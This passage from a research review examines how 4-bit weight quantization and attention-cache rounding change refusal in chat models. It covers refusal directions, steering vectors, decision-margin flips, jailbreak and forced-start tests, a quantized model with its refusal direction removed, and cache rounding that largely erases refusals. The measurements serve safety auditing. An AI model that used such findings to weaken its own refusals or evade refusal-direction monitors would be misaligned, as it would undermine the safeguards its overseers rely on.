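These tests used the direction recomputed inside each copy. A safety monitor built on the original model and then run on the quantized copy would use the original direction instead, and the geometry suggests that this should mostly work. The two directions have a cosine of 0.965, so removing the original direction from the copy would shrink the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts to 26% of its length. The model might still refuse some requests because of the remaining gap.

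Varshney ran this experiment and scored 45,000 replies, but withheld the refusal rates because no one had yet checked the keyword classifier against human judgment. This was reasonable given how much keyword counts distorted other audits, but it leaves the most relevant test of refusal at 4 bits without a published result.

### Steering sentiment and length

Bhandari and Wade planned to study refusal but dropped it. They instead added vectors for sentiment and reasoning length to the activations while the models wrote. They compared 16-bit, 8-bit and NF4 versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and included Gemma-2-9B for reasoning length only. They computed each version's vectors from its own activations.

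For sentiment, getting the same steering effect in the quantized models took 0.74 to 1.12 times the full-precision strength, with no consistent tendency toward more or less. Llama's NF4 vectors rotated the most, by 16 to 19 degrees (cosines of 0.945 to 0.962 with the originals), but this didn't make steering clearly harder.

They also measured how much steering reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. At full precision, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. At 8 bits, the drop was on average 1.0 point smaller than at full precision, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger, which counts as equivalent under their rule. For NF4, the drop was on average 1.7 points smaller, but the interval ran from 6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger, so the comparison was inconclusive.

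Steering appeared to reduce accuracy less under NF4, and most of that difference came from Mistral. NF4 alone had already lowered Mistral's accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, so it had less accuracy left to lose when steered. The other three models lost at most 5 points from NF4 alone.

Reasoning length was harder to control at every precision. Steering could lengthen answers gradually, but beyond a certain strength the model wrote until it hit the 2,048-token limit, and stronger steering made it fail completely. Steering toward shorter answers cut their length by only 12 to 30% before the model abruptly produced nothing. Steering worked reliably on Mistral only at strengths between −4 and 4, but on Gemma it worked between −200 and 200, partly because Gemma's activations are much larger.

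These limits were much the same at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but the loss in accuracy varied more. Lengthening Llama's answers lowered accuracy by about 2 points at full precision and 23 at 8 bits, though the 8-bit drop varied so much between runs that the difference may be noise.

### Using the original vector on a quantized model

Bhandari and Wade left open whether a vector from the original model works on the quantized one, and Makarov tested this for toxicity. The simplest vector was the average activation on non-toxic comments minus the average on toxic ones. Makarov also tested more elaborate methods that cluster the activations, match each toxic cluster with similar non-toxic ones, and shift each token's activation based mainly on the nearest clusters.

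On the NF4 models, vectors fitted at full precision worked about as well as vectors refitted on the quantized activations. Across 24 comparisons, the full-precision vectors never produced significantly more toxicity than the refitted ones. For the simple vector and the main clustered methods, the 95% intervals rule out an increase of more than 14% of the toxicity that remains after simple steering. In one clustered method, the refitted version did worse in four of six comparisons, but that method is unstable even when refitted at full precision.

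At the highest strength, the best clustered method removed 88 to 92% of the toxicity in the quantized models. It also kept its advantage over the simple vector. On Granite-3.1-2B, for example, it left 56 to 60% less toxicity than the simple vector after quantization, compared with 61% less at full precision.

This is good evidence that a direction can keep its causal effect at 4 bits. It is only indirect evidence about refusal, because both models were base models without chat training. Strong steering may also hide small losses that would matter in ordinary use. Before any steering, NF4 raised average toxicity, the behaviour the vector controls, by 12% in Granite and 8% in Gemma-2-2B, though the Gemma increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The vector still worked in both models despite these changes.

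### Does a quantized model still recognize danger?

A model might recognize that a request is dangerous and answer it anyway. To measure recognition separately from refusal, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues used the Jacobian lens in *Silent Alarm* (2026). The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. Researchers can use it to translate an activation into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to use later, whether or not it does.

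They took the top 100 words at each layer just before the reply began and counted how many were on a fixed safety list, with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", and how many were on a compliance list, with words such as "sure" and "step". They did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 safe requests that sound alarming.

The safety score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more safety words than a random safe one. A score of 0.5 means the model's internal words don't distinguish the two, and 1 means they always do. The compliance score is the same probability for compliance words, so a rise means these words have shifted towards harmful requests.

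At 8 bits, the safety score changed by at most 0.011 in any of the six models tested. The table shows the NF4 results for the four ordinary chat models and their replies to the harmful requests.

| Model | Safety score, 16-bit → NF4 | Compliance score, 16-bit → NF4 | Harmful replies, 16-bit → NF4 | Refusals, 16-bit → NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% | 38.3% → 40.3% |
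| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% | 70.6% → 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% | 75.4% → 78.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% | 95.8% → 96.2% |

Recognition was well preserved except in the smallest model. The compliance score rose in all four models, but under NF4 none of them gave more harmful replies and all refused slightly more often. Prosvirnin and colleagues' own behavioural results therefore don't support their claim that growing compliance on dangerous prompts is the main vulnerability of quantized models. The compliance score is also ambiguous, since polite refusals contain many of the same words as compliant replies. Gemma had the highest compliance score and also refused the most.

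The internal scores could still give early warning of damage that these requests are too easy to reveal. Testing that would require harder requests on which the quantized models fail.

Prosvirnin and colleagues also quantized a version of Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed. The removal seems to have survived 4-bit rounding almost completely. Under NF4, the share of harmful replies dropped only from 90.4% to 87.5%, and the model still produced no recognizable refusals. Its safety score rose from 0.593 to 0.679 because the average number of safety words fell further on safe requests (from 19.1 to 13.5) than on harmful ones (from 18.5 to 15.2). The drop on harmful requests is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that rounding partly erased the edit and restored the lost recognition.

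## If the direction survives, why does refusal still change?

Even when quantization barely moves a model's refusal direction, small errors can change its response to prompts it was almost equally likely to refuse or answer. If the errors behave like random noise, they push some prompts towards refusal and others towards compliance, so the overall refusal rate hardly changes. The rate changes when the errors push many prompts the same way. This happened in two of the three small chat models that Kaya quantized to 4 bits, with the refusal rate rising in one and falling in the other.

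### Decision margins

Suppose a model refuses when some internal score m is above zero and complies when it is below. The decision margin is |m|, the score's distance from zero. Rounding changes the score to m + ε, and the choice flips only if the error ε has the opposite sign to m and is larger than the margin. If ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance of a flip is

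P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.5, a prompt with a margin of 0.5 has a 16% chance of flipping. At a margin of 1 the chance is 2.3%, and at a margin of 2 it is about 0.003%. A perfectly balanced prompt flips half the time.

In practice, flips concentrate among nearly balanced choices. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined about 100,000 token choices in each of two language models after rounding their weights and activations to 4 bits. Among choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other. With σ fitted to the data, the formula's predictions were off by an average of 0.1 percentage points in the first model and 0.8 in the second.

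Blagojevich and Sunderland found the same concentration in their models that choose from fixed lists of answers. The original version of one model gave its top answer a probability below 70% on only 16% of the questions, but those questions accounted for 90% of the flips under Q4_K_M. Under NVFP4, another 4-bit format, answers also changed on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

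Harder tests should therefore produce more flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced flips as a measure of compression damage. It found that one 4-bit method switched 8 to 16% of answers between right and wrong on MMLU, but only 3 to 6% on an easier test. Accuracy changed by at most 1% for most of the methods and models the paper covered.

The same pattern appears in social bias. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* covers 50 quantized models and reports that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

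### A test on reward models

A chat model's decision margin for refusal is hard to measure because the model never outputs a refusal score. Decision margins are easier to measure in a reward model, which gives each reply a score that developers use to train chat models or to pick the best of several replies. The margin between two replies is the difference between their scores.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, used this to test the noise formula on several 4-bit methods and eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They gave each model 2,985 pairs of replies and took σ to be the standard deviation of the change in the score difference. NF4 lowered the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but it changed 119 of the model's decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

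In all 30 combinations of model and method, between 89% and 100% of the flips had an original margin of less than 2σ. The formula was less accurate about the number of flips, predicting too many in all 30 settings, even when Shewale and colleagues measured σ on half of the pairs and tested the prediction on the other half. For the Llama-based model under NF4, the formula predicted 7.3% and the researchers observed 3.8%.

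They leave this gap unexplained. It may arise partly because the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution in the settings they list. A few very large errors raise σ, so most errors are smaller than they would be under a normal distribution with the same σ, and they cause fewer flips.

The formula predicted too few flips in two of six settings with generative judges, which are chat models asked to say which of two replies is better. The gap was small in one setting. In the other, simple 4-bit rounding of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted a flip rate of 23.6% and the observed rate was 37.6%. Many of these flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where the formula predicts almost none. This failure matters more for refusal than the good fit on reward models does, because a judge, like a model that refuses, makes its choice by writing a token.

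Larger reward models were more stable. Under NF4, 25% of comparisons had margins below 2σ in the 0.6-billion-weight model, compared with 7% in the 8-billion-weight model from the same family. The audits of refusal found no such clear relation with size.

The study also found errors that were not centred on zero. Shewale and colleagues had two judge models, each with about 7 billion weights, compare a correct solution with a wrong but persuasive one. Under NF4, Qwen2.5-7B's average margin in favour of the correct reply fell by 0.9σ, while Mistral-7B's rose by 0.37σ. Qwen became easier to fool, with 73 flips towards the wrong reply and 35 towards the correct one, while Mistral became harder to fool, with 61 flips towards the wrong reply and 125 towards the correct one.

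### Noise, shrinkage and shift

A fuller description of what rounding does to a margin has three parts:

m_quantized = c·m + b + noise

The factor c stretches or shrinks every margin, and b shifts every score by the same amount. Shrinkage alone never flips a choice, because multiplying m by a positive number can't change its sign. But it moves every margin closer to zero, so noise can flip more choices. With σ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.8, and the prompt's chance of flipping rises from 2.3% to 5.5%.

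A shift changes the refusal rate much more than noise of the same size does. Suppose 1,000 prompts have scores spread evenly between −10 and 10. Noise with σ = 1 flips about 40 of them, 20 in each direction, and leaves the refusal rate unchanged. A shift of −1 flips 50, all from refusal to compliance, and the refusal rate falls by 5 points.

Studies disagree about which part dominates. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied 16 models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to Kaya's summary, they found that quantization shrinks decision margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Khan and Tiwari (2026) describe the proposed shrinkage as roughly linear in *Sirius-Tiamat*, which corresponds to a constant c below 1.

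In Khan and Tiwari's own model, a text classifier with 421 million weights, the margins moved by an offset, without this shrinkage. The original margin was still a good guide to which choices would flip under 4-bit rounding. In 91% of cases, a choice that flipped had a smaller original margin than one that didn't.

In the reward models, Shewale and colleagues did find shrinkage, with c between 0.62 and 1.03 in the settings they list. But adding c and b to the noise formula improved its predictions on new comparisons in only 17 of the 30 settings. Shrinkage therefore occurs in some models, but it doesn't yet predict flips reliably.

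Quantization can also shift a model's behaviour by introducing a new bias. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) quantized two small models and measured how strongly each favoured particular answer positions in multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, this bias was 0.53 in the 0.6-billion-weight model and 0.12 in the 1.7-billion-weight model. The expected value from the loss of accuracy alone was 0.06 for both.

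*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) tests refusal most directly. It looks at the margin for the first token of the reply and compares the effect of real 4-bit errors with that of random noise in the weights. According to Kaya, the noise model predicted too few flips, but the refusals that broke were the ones that had the smallest margins in the original model, so the margin helps identify which refusals are at risk.

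### Why some inputs suffer larger errors

The formula uses a single σ for every input, but rounding disturbs some inputs much more than others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 3-bit and 4-bit quantization worsened four models' predictions on 10,000 web documents. The models had 7 to 70 billion weights, and the quantization methods included GPTQ, AWQ and NF4.

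The methods mostly failed on the same documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between their errors was 0.82. Chang and colleagues also listed the worst tenth of documents for each of two methods. About half of the documents on either list were on both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The documents with the largest errors had smaller activations in the residual stream. At the last layer of the 3-bit models, the correlation between activation size and error averaged between −0.66 and −0.80, depending on the model. Chang and colleagues attribute this to RMSNorm, the normalization step before each block. It divides an activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each channel by a learned weight. In the last few layers, the channels with the largest outliers often have the smallest learned weights.

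This can reverse the order of sizes. In a made-up example, two activations are (40, 2, 2, 2) and (10, 2, 2, 2), and the learned weights are 0.05 for the first channel and 1 for the others.

| | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Before RMSNorm | (40, 2, 2, 2) | (10, 2, 2, 2) |
| Root-mean-square size | 20.1 | 5.3 |
| After RMSNorm | (0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.09, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38) |
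| Length after RMSNorm | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The second activation started out smaller but is more than three times as long as the first when it enters the next block. The block multiplies its input by quantized weights, so a longer input produces a larger error, and these errors build up over many layers.

Keeping the late layers at higher precision did little to prevent this. In a 3-bit model with 12 billion weights, perplexity on the worst documents was 8.67, compared with 5.60 for the original. Restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05. In another test, Chang and colleagues kept the 3-bit weights but replaced the outputs of the MLP gates in the upper half of the layers with the original model's values. These gates control what each MLP passes on. The replacement lowered perplexity to 6.13. The damage came mainly from errors already accumulated in the activations.

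If refusal works the same way, some prompts will be disturbed more than others under almost any method, and those that also have narrow margins will be the most likely to flip. But Chang and colleagues measured predictions on web text, not refusals. Their results also cover only the size of the error, not its direction, so two methods could disturb the same prompts and still push them towards different answers.

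### Does the size of the error matter, or its pattern?

Kaya tried to distinguish between two explanations for changes in refusal. Refusal might be generally fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding shifts it the same way in a given model. Or the change might depend on the specific pattern of rounding errors in each build.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build used round-to-nearest with groups of 64 weights, and an 8-bit build served as a control. Kaya tested the models in two ways:

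- With a free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a request in text designed to get past refusal, and began its own reply.
- With a forced start, the model received 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue from there. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, so this tests how easily it gives way.

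Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

A changed label on a single prompt is weak evidence that quantization damaged the model. The 8-bit builds, which served as a control, predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, and with a forced start they changed the share of harmful replies by at most 1.2 points. Yet the judge's label changed on 3 to 10% of prompts. Two replies sampled from the same unquantized model got different labels on 15% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 19% for Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya therefore compared overall rates instead of relying on individual label changes.

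At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the quantized copy complied on 13. With a forced start, the quantized copy gave harmful replies exactly as often as the original.

After quantization, Llama-3.2-3B refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusal of plainly worded safe requests stayed about the same. The model seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style rather than better at recognizing harm, although the result on harmless requests comes from an exploratory test without correction for multiple comparisons.

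In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of harmful replies instead rose with a forced start, from 18.0% to 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 points (interval 2.8 to 9.8). With a free start, the share did not change significantly. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's change is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 800 of the forced-start replies by hand, without seeing which build had produced them. By those labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 33.4. Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the automatic judge came from replies that had begun to comply when they reached the 128-token limit, which Kaya usually counted as harmful and the judge often didn't. Kaya was the only human annotator, and nobody labelled Llama-3.2-3B's free-start replies by hand. Unsafe replies there did fall by 7.2 points when scored by a second automatic judge, Meta's Llama Guard.

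### Errors of the same size with other patterns

To test the two explanations, Kaya built models with artificial errors. Let W be the original weights and E the real 4-bit rounding errors, so that the quantized weights are W + E. The mirrored build uses W − E, which reverses the sign of every error. Three shuffled builds rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights. Three Gaussian builds replace them with random noise of the same overall size in each row. One more build halves the real errors, and another doubles them.

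For Llama-3.2-3B, the table shows the change in compliance with jailbreak prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, it shows the change in harmful replies when the start of the reply is forced. Both changes are in percentage points, as measured by the model judge.

| Build | Llama-3.2-3B, free start | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Real 4-bit | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
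| Double the real error | −17.8 | +10.7 |
| Mirrored error | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Shuffled errors | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 |
| Gaussian errors | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 |
| Average of the six random builds | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Kaya also stored W + E as ordinary 16-bit weights. This version behaved much like the real 4-bit one, with changes of −10.7 and +4.8 points, so the shifts come from the errors in the weights, not from how the software computes with 4-bit numbers.

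These results are what one would expect if the specific error pattern sets the direction. For a small error, the change in a prompt's score is approximately

m(W + aE) − m(W) ≈ a·(g·E)

where a is the scale of the error and g is the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a small change in each weight. Doubling a doubles the change, and reversing the sign of E reverses it. A random E is as likely to give a positive g·E as a negative one, so the average over many random patterns is zero.

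If the model were generally fragile and responded only to the size of the disturbance, the real and mirrored errors would change refusal the same way, because they are equally large. The average of the real and mirrored results measures this shared effect. It is −3.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B (interval −6.6 to 0.0) and +1.6 for Qwen2.5-3B, so up to about a third of Llama-3.2-3B's drop could be a general response to disturbance. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results measures the effect that reverses with the error. This effect is larger in both models, at −7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B and +4.6 for Qwen2.5-3B. The mirrored results aren't significant on their own, but the mirrored and real builds clearly differ in each model.

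Random errors can change refusal in a single build even when their average effect is near zero. One Gaussian build made Llama-3.2-3B comply 6.5 points more often, and one shuffled build made it comply 7.3 points less often. The standard deviation across the model's six random builds is about 5 points, so the real build lies less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya's interval for that difference, 5.9 to 12.3 points, reflects the choice of prompts but not the small number of random builds. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of errors determines which way refusal moves, but it can't establish that rounding moves Llama-3.2-3B's refusal more than a typical random error of the same size would. For Qwen2.5-3B, where the random builds vary less, the real build differs from them more clearly.

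The shuffled builds of Llama-3.2-3B averaged −4.8 points, about half the real shift, while the Gaussian builds averaged +2.5. Shuffling rearranges the errors within a group but keeps their sum. If the inputs to a group tend to share a sign, that sum produces a similar error on every prompt, however the errors are arranged. This could explain why part of the shift survived shuffling, but with only three builds of each kind, the difference could also be chance.

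Ordinary quality checks would probably miss some of these changes. With half the real quantization error, Llama-3.2-3B predicted text almost exactly as well as the original but complied 5.8 points less often. At 4 bits, its behaviour changed the most of the three models, even though it lost the least predictive quality. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B lost more quality than any other working build of that model, but its forced-start behaviour did not change.

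### Readings along the refusal direction

Kaya then checked whether the errors change refusal by shifting activations along the refusal direction. For every build and prompt, Kaya took the activation just before the model began to write and projected it onto the original model's refusal direction. If the direction explains the behaviour, the projection should fall when a build becomes more compliant and rise when it becomes less so.

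The average readings of the real builds moved as predicted, falling by 0.80 in Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start and rising by 0.13 in Llama-3.2-3B with a free start. With the errors mirrored, Qwen2.5-3B's reading rose by 0.13 and Llama-3.2-3B's fell by 0.13. Qwen2.5-3B's reading also fell further as the error grew, by 0.36 with the error at half size and by 2.16 at double size.

But the reading moved just as readily in builds whose behaviour stayed the same:

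| Model and build | Test | Change in reading | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, real 4-bit | Forced start | −0.80 | More harmful replies |
| Qwen2.5-3B, real 4-bit | Free start | −1.42 | No significant change |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one Gaussian build | Forced start | −0.66 | No significant change |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 | Forced start | −0.61 | No significant change |
| Llama-3.2-3B, real 4-bit | Free start | +0.13 | Less compliance |
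| Llama-3.2-3B, real 4-bit | Forced start | +0.11 | No change |
| Llama-3.2-3B, double error | Free start | −0.33 | Much less compliance |

In the last row, the build that complied least had a lower reading than the original, which contradicts the prediction. Across all builds, the correlation between reading and compliance was −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B, which is barely significant, and −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is not significant.

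Part of the change in Qwen2.5-3B's reading seems to be a general effect of disturbing the weights. The real and mirrored changes average about −0.34, and a Gaussian error lowered the reading almost as much as the real error did. This general effect would explain why the reading fell in builds that still behaved normally.

The reading also doesn't include the decision margin, which Kaya didn't measure, so a fall of 0.80 could flip the outcome for many prompts or none. Even if a direction keeps a high cosine with the original, as in the 4-bit measurements described earlier, and the average reading along it moves as expected, neither result necessarily predicts what the model will do.

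### Why two AWQ results disagree

Each build has its own pattern of errors, so audits of different builds of the same model can disagree without either being wrong. Among Kaya's other builds, AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift almost fully, at +4.8 points, but not Llama-3.2-3B's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model significantly, although it changed the label on 12 to 16% of prompts. Q4_K_M's larger size doesn't explain the lack of a significant shift, since a round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points.

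Like the default build, Llama-3.2-3B's GPTQ and MXFP4 builds complied less often, by 5.2 and 16.0 points respectively. Yet the weight errors in the MXFP4 build were nearly at right angles to those in the default build, with a typical cosine of 0.07. The shared drop in compliance could be a coincidence, or real rounding errors may tend to make this model refuse more in a way that the six random builds didn't capture.

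Kaya's result for AWQ on Llama-3.2-3B is hard to reconcile with Kadadekar's audit. Kaya's AWQ build complied 1.0 point more often than the original model, with an interval from −3.0 to +4.8. In Kadadekar's audit, the judged refusal rate of the same model fell by 23 points under AWQ. Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap.

One possible explanation is that Kadadekar's baseline and AWQ build used different software, and perhaps different judges. Kaya used the same program, template and judge for both models.

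The two AWQ builds were also made with different tools and settings. Kaya's used groups of 64 weights and took up 4.5 bits per weight, while the audit's used groups of 128 and took up about 4.0. Kaya's experiment suggests that such details can matter, because errors of equal size but different patterns had different effects on the same model.

The prompts may also matter. In Kadadekar's audit, the original model refused every harmful request, according to the judge, so flips could only lower the refusal rate. In Kaya's test, the original complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so flips in both directions could cancel out. Kaya did not test the AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B on plain harmful requests, but did test the default 4-bit build on them without a supplied opening. That build's share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 6.4% to 4.4%.

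The outcomes also differ, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still be too vague or garbled to count as compliance. That could explain some of the 23 points, but probably not most of them unless the AWQ build often wrote poor text. Running both AWQ builds and the 16-bit original in one program, on both sets of prompts and with one judge, would separate the effect of the build from the effects of the prompts and the software.

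## What happens to refusal when the attention cache is rounded?

Chat models refuse almost as reliably as before when their attention cache is rounded to 8 bits in even steps. At 2 bits, all eleven models in the main study lost about half or more of their refusals. At bit widths in between, the loss depends heavily on the model and is largest in models that can no longer predict ordinary text either.

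Nearly all the evidence comes from one group. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, and they give the full results in a longer paper, *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They left the weights at 16 bits. At each layer, they rounded the key and value vectors after the model computed them, then converted them back before attention used them. In the main tests, each token had its own rounding step size, shared by all the channels of its key or value vector.

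The 1,894 prompts included AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, the 250 safe XSTest prompts and 541 tests of instruction following. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled the replies as refusal or compliance. The main tests used no system prompt. (A separate experiment that added one comes up later, with the instruction hierarchy.)

The table gives the share of the original model's AdvBench refusals that turned into compliance.

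| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
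| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, where it lost 28% of its refusals on a small set of direct harmful requests, and at 5 bits it lost 83%. Gemma-2-9B did not begin to fail until 2 bits. Adding up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the requests did not make the damage systematically worse. Qwen failed about as badly as before, and Mistral-7B did no worse.

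### Lost refusals and broken models

Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as the clearest case of silent failure. With a 4-bit cache, it complied with 50 of the 328 prompts it had originally refused (15.2%), while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The 15.2% figure leaves out prompts that flipped from compliance to refusal. There must have been 44 of these, because the model still refused 322 prompts in total. Its overall refusal rate therefore fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%.

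The next table adds the overall refusal rate, the perplexity and the refusal of safe prompts.

| Model and cache | Harmful requests refused | Perplexity | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 63.1% → 61.9% | 5.22 → 5.37 | 7.2% → 6.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | 72.7% → 72.7% | 3.70 → 4.08 | 4.0% → 5.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3-bit | 91.9% → 74.6% | 5.30 → 6.66 | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | 93.8% → 47.7% | 6.86 → 62.1 | 17.2% → 58.0% |
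| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 99.0% → 10.0% | 6.52 → 44,985 | 4.8% → 97.2% |

The results for Mistral and Mixtral look like the noise around a decision margin described in the previous section. The original models refused only 63% and 73% of the requests, so many prompts may well have been near the margin. The flips in the two directions also nearly cancelled out.

Qwen's failure, by contrast, seems broader than a loss of refusal. With a perplexity of 45,000, the model had lost most of its ability to predict text, which any quality check would catch. It also refused nearly all the safe prompts while seeming to comply with most of the harmful ones. Its instruction following declined before its refusals did. At 8 bits, its strict pass rate on the instruction-following tests fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, while it lost only one refusal out of 515.

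Yi-1.5-9B is better evidence of a selective loss than either. At 3 bits, it stopped refusing 96 prompts and started refusing about 6 others. Its perplexity rose by a quarter, and it refused safe prompts no more often than before. Such a model might pass a quality check.

Noise alone can't explain the collapses. Xu and colleagues use the flip formula given earlier to explain why refusal fails so suddenly from one bit width to the next. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes the rounding step 2.3 times as large, so a margin of 3σ shrinks to 1.3σ and the prompt's chance of flipping rises from about 0.1% to 10%. But errors centred on zero, however large, can't flip a prompt more than half the time, and Gemma lost 92% of its refusals at 2 bits. Rounding must have either pushed nearly all of those prompts the same way or broken the model so badly that the idea of a margin no longer applies.

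The labels are also less reliable for damaged models. In Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, 16 prompts lost their refusal label when the researchers rounded only the keys, but kept it when they rounded the values too. Replies to these prompts averaged 1,137 characters with only the keys rounded and 76 with both rounded. The researchers concluded that the shorter replies were garbled text that WildGuard had mislabelled as refusals.

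Two annotators agreed with WildGuard on 94% of a sample of 200 replies from four models. The paper also gives flip rates based on human labels, all close to WildGuard's, but these can't be direct counts from that sample. Llama's rate of 1.0% would require about 100 refused prompts, each with an original and a quantized reply, which would leave almost none of the 200 replies for the other three models.

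### FP8 in a production server

Many servers round the cache to FP8. In a test on 100 AdvBench prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B running in vLLM, a widely used serving program, refused 99 with a 16-bit cache. It refused 93 with the FP8 format E4M3 and 69 with E5M2, which has one fewer fraction bit. This comparison is cleaner than many in the weight audits because all three versions ran in the same program.

A workshop paper also titled *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* calls E5M2 roughly 150 times worse than evenly spaced 8-bit rounding. That ratio is 30.3% divided by 0.2%, and the 0.2% is the single flip out of 515. The loss of 30 refusals is serious regardless of the ratio. However, Qwen-2.5-7B was the most fragile of the eleven models, and the researchers report no FP8 server test for the other ten.

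The FP8 result also fits poorly with the idea that outliers cause the small channels to lose precision, because a floating-point format spaces its values more closely near zero. For an activation near 0.5, E5M2 is more accurate than an evenly spaced 8-bit grid from −60 to 60. It is less accurate for large activations. Between 32 and 64, E5M2 has only the values 32, 40, 48 and 56, so an activation of 60 is off by 4, while the even grid is off by at most 0.24 anywhere. If FP8 damages Qwen but the even grid doesn't, lost precision in the large channels is the more likely cause.

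### How one channel sets the step for the rest

The proposed mechanism starts from the outlier channels described earlier. Let R_c be the range of channel c, meaning its largest value minus its smallest, and let R be the range of the widest channel. If all the channels share one step, b bits give

s = R / (2^b − 1)

and the usual approximation puts the error variance at s²/12 in every channel. If each channel has its own step, the error variance in channel c is R_c²/(12(2^b − 1)²) instead. Now let S be the set of channels that refusal depends on. Averaging over S and dividing one variance by the other cancels the 12 and the bit width, so separate steps reduce the squared error by the fraction

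1 − mean(R_S²) / R²

where mean(R_S²) is the average squared range of the channels in S. At 3 bits, with an outlier channel of range 40, the formula gives:

| Range of the safety channels | Shared step | Own step | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 0.29 | 0.9975 |
| 38 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 0.0975 |

Separate steps remove almost all of the error in the first row. They help little in the second, where the safety channels are nearly as wide as the outlier and so already have a suitable step.

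The formula assumes that errors spread evenly across a step, which is false in the case it is meant to explain. When the step is 5.7, every value in a channel that runs from −1 to 1 rounds to zero. The error is then the signal itself, and its variance is about 0.33 if the values are evenly spread, not the 2.7 that the formula gives. The true reduction is 0.98. The conclusion still holds, because the shared step erases all the channel's information about the prompt.

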